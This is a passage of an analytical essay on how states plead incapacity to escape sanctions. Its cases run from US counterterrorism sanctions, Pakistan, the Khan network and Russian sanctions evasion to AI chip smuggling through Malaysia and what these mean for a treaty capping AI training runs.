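### American sanctions, 1970 to 2005

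Bapat and colleagues tested the model's main prediction, that sanctions are most likely against states of middling capacity. They studied 85 countries where terrorists had attacked American interests between 1970 and 2005, covering 3,725 country-years. The United States imposed sanctions 164 times. They measured capacity by income per person and by two indices of how well a state mobilises its population. On each measure, the likelihood of sanctions rose with capacity and then fell. The number of attacks on American interests in a country had no significant effect, which suggests that the United States was not simply punishing the countries where its interests were attacked most.

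This is decent evidence about weak and middling states but poor evidence about powerful ones. Bapat and colleagues excluded the Group of Eight, NATO allies and other major powers, and their estimates are imprecise for the strongest countries left in the sample. The idea that powerful violators escape because other states would lose too much by punishing them therefore rests mainly on the model and on cases such as Saudi Arabia. Bapat and colleagues add that the United States and the Soviet Union both sponsored terrorist groups and never faced sanctions from the countries those groups attacked.

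The test also counted sanctions officially imposed for reasons other than terrorism. In the mid-1990s, for example, the United States sanctioned Syria for drug trafficking, although few people considered Syria important to the drug trade. Bapat and colleagues suspect that terrorism was the real motive. That is plausible, but some of the 164 sanctions may have been unrelated to terrorism. The data also record only when Washington imposed sanctions, so they can't show whether any of the countries was pretending to be weak.

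### Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan is the model's main example of a state in the middle range. After September 11, 2001, the United States offered it economic and military support if it cooperated against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and threatened isolation and military force if it did not. Its leader, Pervez Musharraf, agreed. American forces used Pakistani bases, and the Pakistani army attacked Taliban strongholds. But in 2004 the Taliban regrouped and began attacking from Pakistan's tribal areas along the Afghan border. Either Musharraf's government was overstretched and needed more help, or it was using some of the American money to support the militants and keep Afghanistan weak.

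There is good evidence that Pakistan was struggling. Thousands of its soldiers died fighting the Taliban, and Musharraf survived several assassination attempts. The state had also never governed the border region in the ordinary way. Ijaz notes in a working paper on military aid and conflict in Pakistan that people there lacked constitutional rights and that a 1901 law remained in force until 2018. This made weak control more believable, though the government was partly responsible for that weakness because it had left the law in place for decades.

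Bapat and colleagues cite more specific evidence of sponsorship, including reports, some published by WikiLeaks, that Pakistan often warned al-Qaeda members of American drone strikes. The ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, reportedly helped smuggle fighters across the border, sheltered them and chose not to arrest members of al-Qaeda and the Haqqani network, a militant group fighting in Afghanistan. In 2011, the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, and Admiral Michael Mullen said that Pakistani support was making the Haqqani network more effective. The same year, American forces found Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, less than a mile from a prestigious military academy.

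The location of bin Laden's house proves little by itself, because it fits incompetence as well as protection. The reported warnings are stronger evidence of protection, since an agency that is merely weak does not tip off the people it is hunting. The army's losses do not rule out sponsorship, because a state can fight militants who threaten it while protecting others who are useful abroad. Bapat and colleagues favor the sponsorship explanation in places, but they also write that outsiders may never know what Pakistan did with the aid.

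Boutton suggests in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) that Pakistan may have been motivated less by sympathy for any jihadist group than by fear of facing India without American support. The Americans had a reason to stay as long as Pakistan had a terrorism problem.

India twice had to judge the same kind of excuse from Pakistan. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, many Indian politicians assumed that Pakistan was responsible. Pakistan replied that militants had acted alone to set the two countries against each other, and its leader, Musharraf, promised to rein them in. He could also argue that he had little reason to order an attack for which he knew India would blame him. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, appeared to accept this, and tensions eased. When the group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai in late 2008, Pakistan again blamed actors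 outside the state. This time India accused Pakistani officials of some complicity and broke off talks on territory and trade. India found the excuse much less convincing than before, although it still could not be sure that the excuse was false.

### Aid that depends on the problem

Pretending to be weak may earn a state money as well as protection. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, models a government that receives American military aid only while terrorists remain active on its territory, and so has little reason to defeat them. The aid may still benefit the United States, because it also discourages the government from making a deal with the terrorists that would bring them closer to power. Bapat found support for both effects in data from 1997 to 2006. Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid,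 and Moral Hazard*, found that aid from Britain, France and Germany creates the same disincentive to defeat terrorists.

Boutton's research suggests that the danger depends on what the recipient fears most. American security aid was associated with more anti-American terrorism when the recipient faced a rival state or was a dictatorship built around one person. Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, had enemies at home. After the United States cut its aid in 2005, he probably learned that Washington saw Yemen without al-Qaeda as just another poor country. Boutton interprets a series of mysterious prison escapes and amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders partly as attempts to restore the aid. After al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official said that "in retrospect, the planned attacks were a blessing for us".

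Indonesia is the counterexample. After the Bali bombing of 2002, the United States expanded military cooperation and helped create an elite counterterrorism force. According to Boutton, Indonesia's democratic government then virtually eliminated transnational terrorism there. He also saw promise in Nigeria and Kenya, because neither faced a serious threat from another state and both had leaders who needed votes. In Kenya, terrorism drove away tourists and hurt the president's popularity. Under a treaty that offers technical help, two governments may likewise ask for the same inspectors and equipment even though only one wants the problem solved.

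Aid can also fail without anyone holding back on purpose. A Cato Institute research brief favours the explanation that military aid feeds corruption and grievances that terrorists can exploit. A violation that continues after years of assistance is therefore a reason to look more closely at the recipient, but it does not prove bad faith.

### Weak when it suits

Governments can also plead weakness to their own citizens. The anthropologist Shalini Randeria (2003), in *Between cunning states and unaccountable international institutions*, calls governments that do this "cunning states". Weak states cannot protect their citizens, she writes, whereas cunning states "do not care to". Bangladesh and Benin are her examples of weak states, and India is her main example of a cunning one.

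In the 1990s, the World Trade Organization required its members to protect new plant varieties, either through patents or through an effective system of their own design. Indian farmers' groups wanted the government to design its own system. One advocacy group, Gene Campaign, drafted an alternative international convention recognising the rights of farmers who breed and save seed. According to Randeria, the government instead presented itself as powerless and blamed the new laws on the trade rules, which let it avoid responsibility for its own choice.

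The claim of powerlessness is suspicious because the same government successfully resisted pressure elsewhere. It refused to let the World Bank's Inspection Panel investigate complaints from Indian citizens who said that Bank projects had harmed them. It declined to make the rupee fully convertible. When lenders demanded privatisation and looser labour laws, it complied only partially or half-heartedly. In a later article, *Rechtspluralismus und überlappende Souveränitäten*, Randeria argues that cunning states show strength or weakness depending on the domestic interests at stake.

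Her example is open to dispute. By her own account, the United States and other exporters of genetic technology were pressing countries not to use the freedom that the rules allowed, and a government may fear the consequences of using a legal option. The bill that India introduced in 1999 also covered farmers' rights, so the government had not completely ignored the campaigners. Her evidence that the government resisted selectively is stronger than her evidence for why it gave way on seeds. Her method is still useful because it compares a government with itself, as Holland did with the Santiago police.

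In *Anthropological Perspectives on the Limits of the State*, Brandel and Randeria later dropped the idea that cunning is mainly a habit of poorer states. They argue that rich states also hand work to private companies, and that an apparent limit on a state's power can be a way of exercising it. A state's wealth is therefore a poor guide to whether its claim of incapacity is honest. Their argument also makes claims of cunning harder to test, because almost any limit on a government could be read as a stratagem.

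### From terrorism to training runs

With some changes, the model also applies to a cap on AI training. The complaining party replaces the government under attack, and a company that wants to exceed the cap replaces the terrorists. The host state may secretly want the training run to go ahead, and might help by warning the company of inspections, or it may want to stop the run but lack the means.

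Unlike the game, which is played only once, chip smuggling goes on for years, so complaining states can learn from a host state's record, as India did between 2001 and 2008. A single large training run is closer to the one-round game. By the time other states stop believing an excuse, the company already has its model. But sanctions in the game are worthwhile because they come while they can still change the outcome. If they come after the run, they can only discourage the next one, and the government has even less reason to bear their cost.

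Capacity is also public in the model, so a sponsor can lie about what it wants but not about how strong it is. The model still suggests why feigning incapacity would be attractive. A sponsor with a capacity of 1.4 runs some risk of sanctions, but it would run none if it could pass for a state with a capacity of 1.1. A state can't easily hide its income or the general quality of its civil service, but few outsiders know whether a particular ministry can read a data centre's power records. Under an AI treaty, a government could therefore misrepresent its capacity as well as its motives.

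The largest problem is with the most powerful states. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and both are so important to other economies that sanctions on them would be extremely expensive. If the model is right, neither would need a convincing excuse. Other governments might conclude that a state with such capable security services had allowed a forbidden run, and still decide not to act. Feigned incapacity would matter more for middling states with large data centres or busy ports, because they could do serious harm and expect serious punishment for it.

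However, powerful states' ability to escape sanctions depends on the stakes. In the example, the disputed issue is worth 1, so sanctions on a known sponsor stop being worthwhile at a capacity of 1.67. If the issue were worth more than 1.2, sanctions would be worthwhile even against a sponsor with the maximum capacity of 2. A government that saw a forbidden training run as a threat to its survival might accept economic losses that it would never accept over terrorism. On the other hand, the United States and China could retaliate, which the foreign state in the model cannot do. It would therefore be wrong to assume that powerful states are always immune, but a treaty that relied on other countries' willingness to sanction them would have a serious weakness.

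### The cost of a false accusation

One could still object that genuine incapacity is common, as the missing ozone reports suggest, and that treating excuses as lies would do more harm than the lies themselves. A weak government that is accused of cheating may lose the money and training it needs to comply, and may decide it is better off outside the treaty. It also has less reason to try to comply if it expects to be accused either way.

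The model of sponsors and hosts supports much of this objection. At a capacity of 1.4, sanctions on a host raise the terrorists' chance of success from 0.21 to 0.75, so the government should hold back unless it is about 94 percent sure. The size of that effect is an assumption, and McLean, Hinkkainen and De la Calle (2018), in *Economic sanctions and the dynamics of terrorist campaigns*, noted that no one had rigorously tested the argument that sanctions weaken states and so strengthen terrorists. But even if sanctions only cancelled out the host's efforts and returned the terrorists' chance to 0.3, the government would still need to be about 88 percent sure, because of the lost trade.

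In an AI agreement, the harm from wrongly penalizing a weak state would depend on the penalty. Cutting the state's general trade could leave it with fewer inspectors. Halting its imports of advanced chips would be less likely to make the violation worse, because it would slow forbidden training whether the government was complicit or helpless. The halt would still hurt hospitals, universities and honest companies that need the chips. Treaty rules can also reduce the reward for feigning weakness, for instance by making help conditional on effort that inspectors can observe.

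The objection is strongest when a government would be punished for a single unexplained failure. It is weaker when the government has turned down help, enforced similar rules without difficulty or warned the people it was supposed to catch. A real lack of capacity does not explain these actions well, and other governments can look for them without assuming that every weak state is lying.

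## Earlier cases in controlled goods and finance

Governments have often had to explain how forbidden goods or dirty money passed through their territory. Some of these explanations were probably honest. To judge them, it helps to know what passed through, what the government said about it, what the government gained, what means it had to stop the traffic, and what it did once tolerating the traffic began to harm its interests.

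### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work and bought much of what he needed abroad. He used centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed, and had parts of the old design left over when he moved to a faster one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he then began exporting centrifuge parts through many of the same channels he had used to import them. His customers included Iran and Libya. In October 2003, Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the ship BBC China, and Pakistan had to confront Khan publicly.

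Libya's order involved suppliers in several countries. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and their drive electronics, partly from European components, and shipped them with false papers to Dubai for repackaging. A Malaysian factory had a contract for up to about 15 percent of the parts. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, also lists middlemen from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, so the network did not depend only on weak states.

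The Malaysian factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, and its contract with a Dubai company was worth $3.4 million. Scomi told The Washington Times (2004) that the buyer never said what the parts were for. According to the Taipei Times (2004), a spokeswoman told reporters that the factory never asked. Malaysia required an export permit for "sensitive items", but Scomi had not applied for one because nothing about the order seemed unusual. In effect, the government had left it to the exporter to notice that something was wrong.

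The Malaysian government gained nothing obvious from the order. However, the largest shareholder in Scomi's parent company was the son of Abdullah Badawi, who became prime minister in October 2003. OODA Loop (2004) notes that the son had no management role. The police said that foreign intelligence services had identified the middleman, a Sri Lankan named B. S. A. Tahir. The government may well not have known about the parts, and its rules made it unlikely to find out.

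The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Dubai, had no general law on export controls at the time. Dubai's economy relied on moving goods quickly with few checks, so the lack of a law also helped business. This looks more like avoidable incapacity than a lack of means, since the UAE was able to run one of the world's busiest ports and could also have written an export law.

Pakistan is harder to excuse. Its government said that Khan had acted on his own, but NTI notes that it had issued export control rules since 1998, and Khan made his sales through the purchasing network that its own nuclear programme had depended on. It also guarded him closely. After a Dutch court overturned his conviction in 1985, prosecutors did not renew the charges, partly because Pakistani security made it impossible to serve him a summons. His guards were well placed to notice whom he met, though a scientist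 with that much protection may have been able to do as he liked.

After the exposure, Pakistan's president pardoned Khan. The authorities kept him under house arrest and detained several scientists and security officials for questioning, but they did not let foreign investigators interview Khan. That might have protected Pakistan's nuclear secrets or officials who knew about the sales. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial in 2004 but did not pass a broad law on strategic exports until 2010. The UAE passed its law in 2007. Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2007), found that courts had by then imposed sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. It also found that governments had cooperated poorly, possibly because some wanted to protect their intelligence sources.

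The new laws did not end the trade. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* traces a network in Pakistan and the UAE that continued to obtain goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme. But continued violations after a reform are weak evidence of bad faith. The Institute for Science and International Security studied networks in Dubai and Malaysia that allegedly obtained American goods for Iran and concluded that even the strict American system remained open to such schemes.

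### Western goods re-exported to Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned exports to Russia of goods its arms industry needs. They eventually agreed on a list of 50 "common high priority" items, from microchips to bearings. Wiśniewska (2025), in *A Game of Cat and Mouse*, counts 141 countries that voted to condemn the invasion at the United Nations but only 39 that imposed economic restrictions. The other governments had not promised to impose restrictions, but their behaviour still shows what they were able to stop.

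Trade through some of these countries grew quickly. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, found that Russia's imports of restricted goods more than tripled from Turkey and rose elevenfold from Armenia between 2021 and 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that the UAE's microchip deliveries to Russia grew fifteenfold in 2022, although its total exports to Russia remained small.

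Intermediary countries gained from the trade. Local companies earned a margin on each sale, and Wiśniewska notes that re-exporters had to pay taxes and customs duties there. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that the prices Russia paid for strategic goods rose by 122 percent, and attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to larger profit margins.

Governments outside the coalition did not officially endorse the evasion, but Wiśniewska found that they typically did nothing about it until Western governments pressed them. A UAE official said the country limited re-exports of goods with military uses, according to The Gaze, but outsiders can't easily check this because the UAE publishes no trade statistics by product. In Central Asia, Kyrgyzstan recorded about $5.5 billion of imports from China in 2024, while China recorded about $20 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan. Some of the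 missing goods probably went to Russia, but the gap was already $6 billion in 2021, before the invasion, so poor record-keeping or ordinary smuggling may explain part of it.

In December 2023, the United States authorised secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with the main target, on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. These banks risked losing access to the American financial system. Banks in Turkey, the UAE and China responded by delaying or refusing Russian payments (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In July 2024, the US Treasury reportedly sent India's banking association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat, and in August an American official visited Turkey to warn of "consequences".

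The table shows monthly exports of high-priority goods to Russia. The Turkish figures are from The Moscow Times' *Turkey Quietly Blocks Military-Linked Goods Exports to Russia After U.S. Warnings* (2024), which relays Financial Times reporting. The other entries are from the first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026).

| Exporter | Goods | Peak month | Later |
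|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | High-priority goods | $38 million (December 2022) | $4.1 million (August 2024) |
| India | Electronic parts, navigation equipment, cameras | $137 million (August 2024) | $7 million (September 2024) |
| Malaysia | Bearings, optical and other mechanical parts | $20 million (August 2024) | Under $1 million (most of 2025) |
| Kazakhstan | All high-priority goods | No figures after February 2024 | No figures |
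| UAE | All high-priority goods | No figures by product | No figures by product |

The Indian case is the clearest, because trade fell by 95 percent in one month, soon after the warning to the banks. Turkey's computerized customs system began blocking these shipments only in autumn 2024, after exports had already fallen most of the way from their peak. Bankers' fear of American penalties probably explains part of that earlier decline. Turkey had also banned the transit of restricted goods in March 2023, under Western pressure.

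The issue was politically sensitive, so Turkey did not announce the new block. A government may therefore enforce more than it admits, to avoid offending a partner that profits from the violations. The block did not cover shipments to Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and some of the goods were apparently taking those routes instead.

Studies disagree about how much Russia lost. Emlinger and Lefebvre compared supplies product by product and concluded that, by 2023, countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supplies of 73 percent of strategic products. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, added up the value of all high-priority goods and found that Russia's imports of them had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Counting products treats a cheap bearing and an advanced processor as equal. The total value depends mostly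 on exporting countries' reports, and the threat of sanctions gives those countries a reason to underreport.

The newest evidence on European goods suggests that pressure helped. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, found that stronger enforcement and political pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 cut exports to 8 percent of their pre-war level. De La Feld (2026), in *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*, reports from the same research that indirect exports were 13 to 24 percent of the pre-war average until January 2024 and then fell to 6 percent. The European Union also extended its ban to more kinds of goods, so pressure on intermediaries can't explain the whole decline. Even after the decline, 36 percent of the European military goods reaching Russia passed through Turkey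 and 10 percent through the UAE.

China was much harder to influence. Risinger and Hilgenstock put its share of Russia's high-priority imports at 25 to 30 percent before the war and 75 to 85 percent now. Wiśniewska writes that pressure largely worked on countries such as Turkey, which earn much more from trade with the West than with Russia. This fits the model of sponsors and hosts, in which punishing the most valuable trading partners would hurt the punishing state too much.

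### Asking for an untraceable company

Trade figures reflect both a government's laxity and the demand for its services. A port may handle more forbidden goods simply because it is closer to the buyer. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman avoided this problem by making similar requests to firms all over the world.

Researchers tested whether firms follow a rule against money laundering. A shell company has no real business of its own, and criminals can use one to hold money without revealing that it is theirs. International standards therefore require firms that set up companies to collect proof of the customer's identity. The researchers posed as customers and asked for companies without providing such proof. Some of these customers looked harmless, while others looked like money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. *Global Shell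 Games*, a paper by Sharman, reports that the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens complied most often, followed by firms in developing countries and then firms in rich countries. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that an untraceable company was three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country.

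The ranking is nearly the opposite of what a shortage of capacity would produce. Many tax havens are small islands with small civil services, while the United States and Britain have some of the world's most capable financial regulators. The rule is also cheap to follow, because a firm only has to ask for documents and check them, so rich countries could have made their firms comply.

A likely reason for the difference is that rich countries had spent years threatening tax havens with blacklists, while nobody could credibly threaten the rich countries. In much of the United States, the law did not require firms to find out who really owned the companies they set up, although the government had the means to enforce such a requirement.

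However, the experiment measured what firms did, and governments are only one influence on firms' behavior. A firm in the Cayman Islands may check passports because it fears losing its foreign bank, whatever the local regulator does. The email exchanges also ended before any company was formed, so some firms that seemed careless might have asked for documents later.

The researchers also varied what the emails said. In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), their summary for the American Journal of Political Science, they report that mentioning international law had no significant effect and that offering to pay extra reduced compliance. When an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the American tax authority, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also asked for proper documents. Both can fall because a firm can ignore the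 email, which turns away a suspicious customer but leaves no record for the police.

### The United Arab Emirates under the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries it monitors closely because of weaknesses in their controls. The UAE was on the list from 4 March 2022 to 23 February 2024 (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2024).

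The main complaint was that the UAE's authorities did too little, given the country's risks as a financial centre. Transparency International's *Unfinished business* lists what the task force wanted, including more investigations and prosecutions, better cooperation with other countries and more reports of suspicious transactions. The UAE was rich enough to afford investigators, but it attracted money from all over the world and could lose some of it by being strict.

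Enforcement then grew quickly. In 2023, the central bank made 181 on-site examinations of financial institutions and imposed fines of about 114 million dirhams ($31 million), according to Unlock Blockchain. Akin Gump's *The UAE Anti-Money Laundering Landscape* puts the bank's 2025 fines at more than 370 million dirhams ($101 million), and reports cancelled licences and new powers for the financial intelligence unit to freeze assets. The task force cited extra resources for financial intelligence and more investigations, prosecutions and requests for help from other countries when it removed the UAE from the list, S&P Global reported. The UAE Embassy (2024) in Washington called the removal a testimony to the country's progress.

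Fines may have grown because supervisors were stricter or picked larger cases, or because banks broke the rules more often, so larger fines do not prove that less dirty money came in. Property was another concern. S&P Global estimated that buyers had paid for 287 billion dirhams' worth of property without mortgages, some of it perhaps in cash. When its reporters asked about this, a spokesperson for the Dubai government said that federal regulations governed the matter, and the federal government did not respond.

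It is also unclear how much the grey list hurt the UAE. fDi Intelligence found that foreign investors announced record numbers of projects there in both 2022 and 2023, while the country was on the list. The government may have acted because it feared losing business later, or because it cared about its reputation. Either way, it tightened financial supervision in the same two years in which controlled goods were passing through its territory to Russia. Different agencies handle banks and cargo, so this doesn't show that officials let the cargo through on purpose, but it does make a general lack of administrative capacity a poor explanation for the shipments.

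### What a sudden improvement proves

A government that starts enforcing within weeks of a threat may have been able to do so all along. This was probably true of Turkey. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relays reports that Turkish customs had already blocked similar goods of European origin when it began to block American ones. It did not need new inspectors or laws to block the American goods, so Turkey probably delayed because it did not want to act until it was threatened.

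The inference is much weaker when anything besides the threat has changed. In the extended version of Wolford and Rider's model, a threatened sanction adds an amount S to the cost of tolerating violations, so a government enforces only if

k(vx − c) ≤ dD − B + S.

Suppose the agreed terms are 0.45, so each government needs a penalty of 0.08, and each government's share of the harm is 0.1. A capable government with a k of 1 can enforce for 0.08, but it gains 0.12 from violations, so it is better off by 0.02 if it does nothing. A weaker government gains nothing from violations, but its k is 2, so enforcement would cost it 0.16. Neither government enforces. Now another country threatens both with a sanction worth 0.12. Tolerating violations would then leave the first government worse off by 0.10 and the second by 0.22, so both start to enforce. An observer sees the same sudden improvement in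 both, although only the first was unwilling. The second had been unable to enforce at a cost it would accept, until the threat made it willing to accept a higher one.

Pressure can also make enforcement itself easier. When the UAE gave its financial intelligence units more resources, it gained a capacity it had lacked, although it could have afforded them earlier. Information can matter as much as money. Malaysian police could hardly stop Tahir before foreign intelligence services had identified him, and the list of 50 high-priority goods gave customs officers specific product codes to look for. A foreign threat can also help officials who already wanted to enforce a rule, because they can tell exporters and other ministries that the alternative is worse.

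Sometimes the government does very little and others enforce the rules. A bank in Dubai that refuses a Russian payment to protect its access to dollars makes the UAE look stricter, whatever its government wants. The New Arab's *UAE banks 'rejecting Russian payments for China goods'* (2024) relayed reports of such refusals in August 2024. Enforcement may also only appear to improve. If traders move to another country, or a government stops publishing its figures, recorded exports fall while the goods still arrive.

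The speed of improvement helps separate these explanations because, as Dewey and colleagues argue, real capacity changes slowly. A ministry can switch on a block in an existing customs system in days, but it needs months or years to train investigators. Slow improvement is less informative because it could reflect either new capacity or a reluctant government giving way gradually.

Suppose foreign help halves both governments' costs in the example, to 0.04 and 0.08, and the threat then ends. The second government will keep enforcing, because 0.08 is less than its share of the harm. The first will stop, because it still gains more from violations than it loses.

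The UAE's central bank imposed larger fines after the country left the grey list, which is consistent with a lasting change. But the country was still under some pressure, because the European Union kept it on its own high-risk list until 2025, as Gulf News reports, and the task force had told it to sustain its improvements.

The evidence on trade with Russia is mixed. *Dropping the Baton* (2025), a report by the opposition party's staff on the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees, says the United States had paused new sanctions on Russia by August 2025. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) describes findings that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025. Kharon reports that the European Union later took action against Kyrgyzstan over what it called a "continuing and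 particularly high risk" of circumvention. This looks like the behavior of the unwilling government in the example. Yet Malaysia's exports stayed low through most of 2025, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that Western goods once destined for Russia were passing through Russia's customs union with Central Asian states on a large scale. Chinese goods may be taking that route instead, but Kazakhstan's missing figures make it hard to know.

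## AI chips diverted through Southeast Asia

Gaps in trade figures also obscure how American AI chips reach China. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced chips out of China, but smugglers have sent many there through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and their neighbours. None of these governments broke a treaty by letting the chips through, because the controls are American law. Each has still had to explain what happened on its territory, and each may again have lacked the duty, means, information or will to stop the shipments.

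The US Commerce Department introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Even a foreign company that bought the chips legally needs a licence to resell them in China. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, made a weaker model called the H20 to comply with the rules. In April 2025 the department required a licence for that model too, but lifted the requirement in July. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls and can put a foreign company on its Entity List. Anyone selling American technology to a listed company needs a licence and is likely to be refused.

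### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the fullest estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. This figure measures computing power, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one H100. The group is 90 percent confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of China's AI compute at the low end of that range and would have supplied most of it at the high end.

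Epoch AI combined two separate calculations. One starts with diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden buyers. Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been sent to China in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

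The last step, estimating the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters had detected, affects the total most. Epoch AI assumed a share of about a quarter, but thought that anything from 10 to 80 percent was plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, smugglers moved 250,000 in total at a detection rate of 80 percent, or 2 million at 10 percent.

The other calculation starts with sales inside China. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers of smuggled chips, some offering a few dozen chips a month and others filling orders for thousands. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for the number of chips each sold per year, then added an allowance for chips bought without a dealer.

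| Calculation | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the legal supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two results are reasonably close, but this only modestly supports either, because both rely on press reports and their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, starting from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI took much of its market calculation from the same study.

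Two alleged cases account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI infers from other passages in the indictment that they believe at least half of the total did. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that has denied wrongdoing.

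The shipments that researchers can trace in public records add up to far less than the larger estimates. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS is surely right that the records miss most of the trade, because smugglers rarely describe their cargo accurately. But that means the larger estimates depend on a few unproven cases and an assumption about how much trade went unrecorded.

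### A $3.2 billion gap between two customs services

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on indictments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia, where exporting the chips now requires a permit. Buyers have less reason to lie when the chips reach China, where selling them is legal.

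At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy servers with the computing power of about 180,000 H100s. That would be a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, which would make Malaysia an important route but not the only one.

A gap can also have innocent causes. Customs services usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, but exports by their next known destination. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it through a dealer in Hong Kong, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. The two countries may also classify the same goods differently, one as servers and the other as parts. And many servers contain no restricted chips.

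Researchers could narrow this down by checking whether the same gap existed before October 2022, as the Kyrgyz gap did before the invasion of Ukraine. They could also check whether Malaysia's figures disagree with those of countries that can buy the chips freely. Even if smuggled servers made up the whole gap, that would not show that Malaysian officials knew about them. For most of those two years, Malaysia had no rule that would have led officials to look for them.

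### Renting chips instead of moving them

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country by taking its data there. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that the engineers' company had previously rented the machines through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a business in Malaysia instead.

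American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips outside China as long as neither the customer nor the purpose is on a prohibited list, according to Epoch AI, which leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate. A host state that allows such rentals is therefore usually not tolerating a breach of American law. But it might be tolerating a breach of a treaty that capped training runs, because such a cap would apply to how chips are used as well as where they go.

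Malaysia is poorly placed to notice diverted chips. In June 2025, The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* pointed out that the country did not regulate servers or AI training services as dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). Its data centres do not have to disclose their end users, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of the sector's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia is stricter than the Malaysian government, requiring its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business below half of their sales.

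The US government has since issued guidance that treats a subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese wherever it operates. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* explains that this is hard to apply because Chinese firms often own their subsidiaries through layers of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and the owners change with mergers and reorganisations. In mid-November 2026, Malaysia was still preparing for possible American controls on remote computing deals.

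### Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026

Megaspeed rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, many of them in Malaysia. C4ADS, citing press reports, calls it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports, and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the remaining 50,000 as allegedly diverted, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China. Some may have been in storage or in buildings that Nvidia did not visit.

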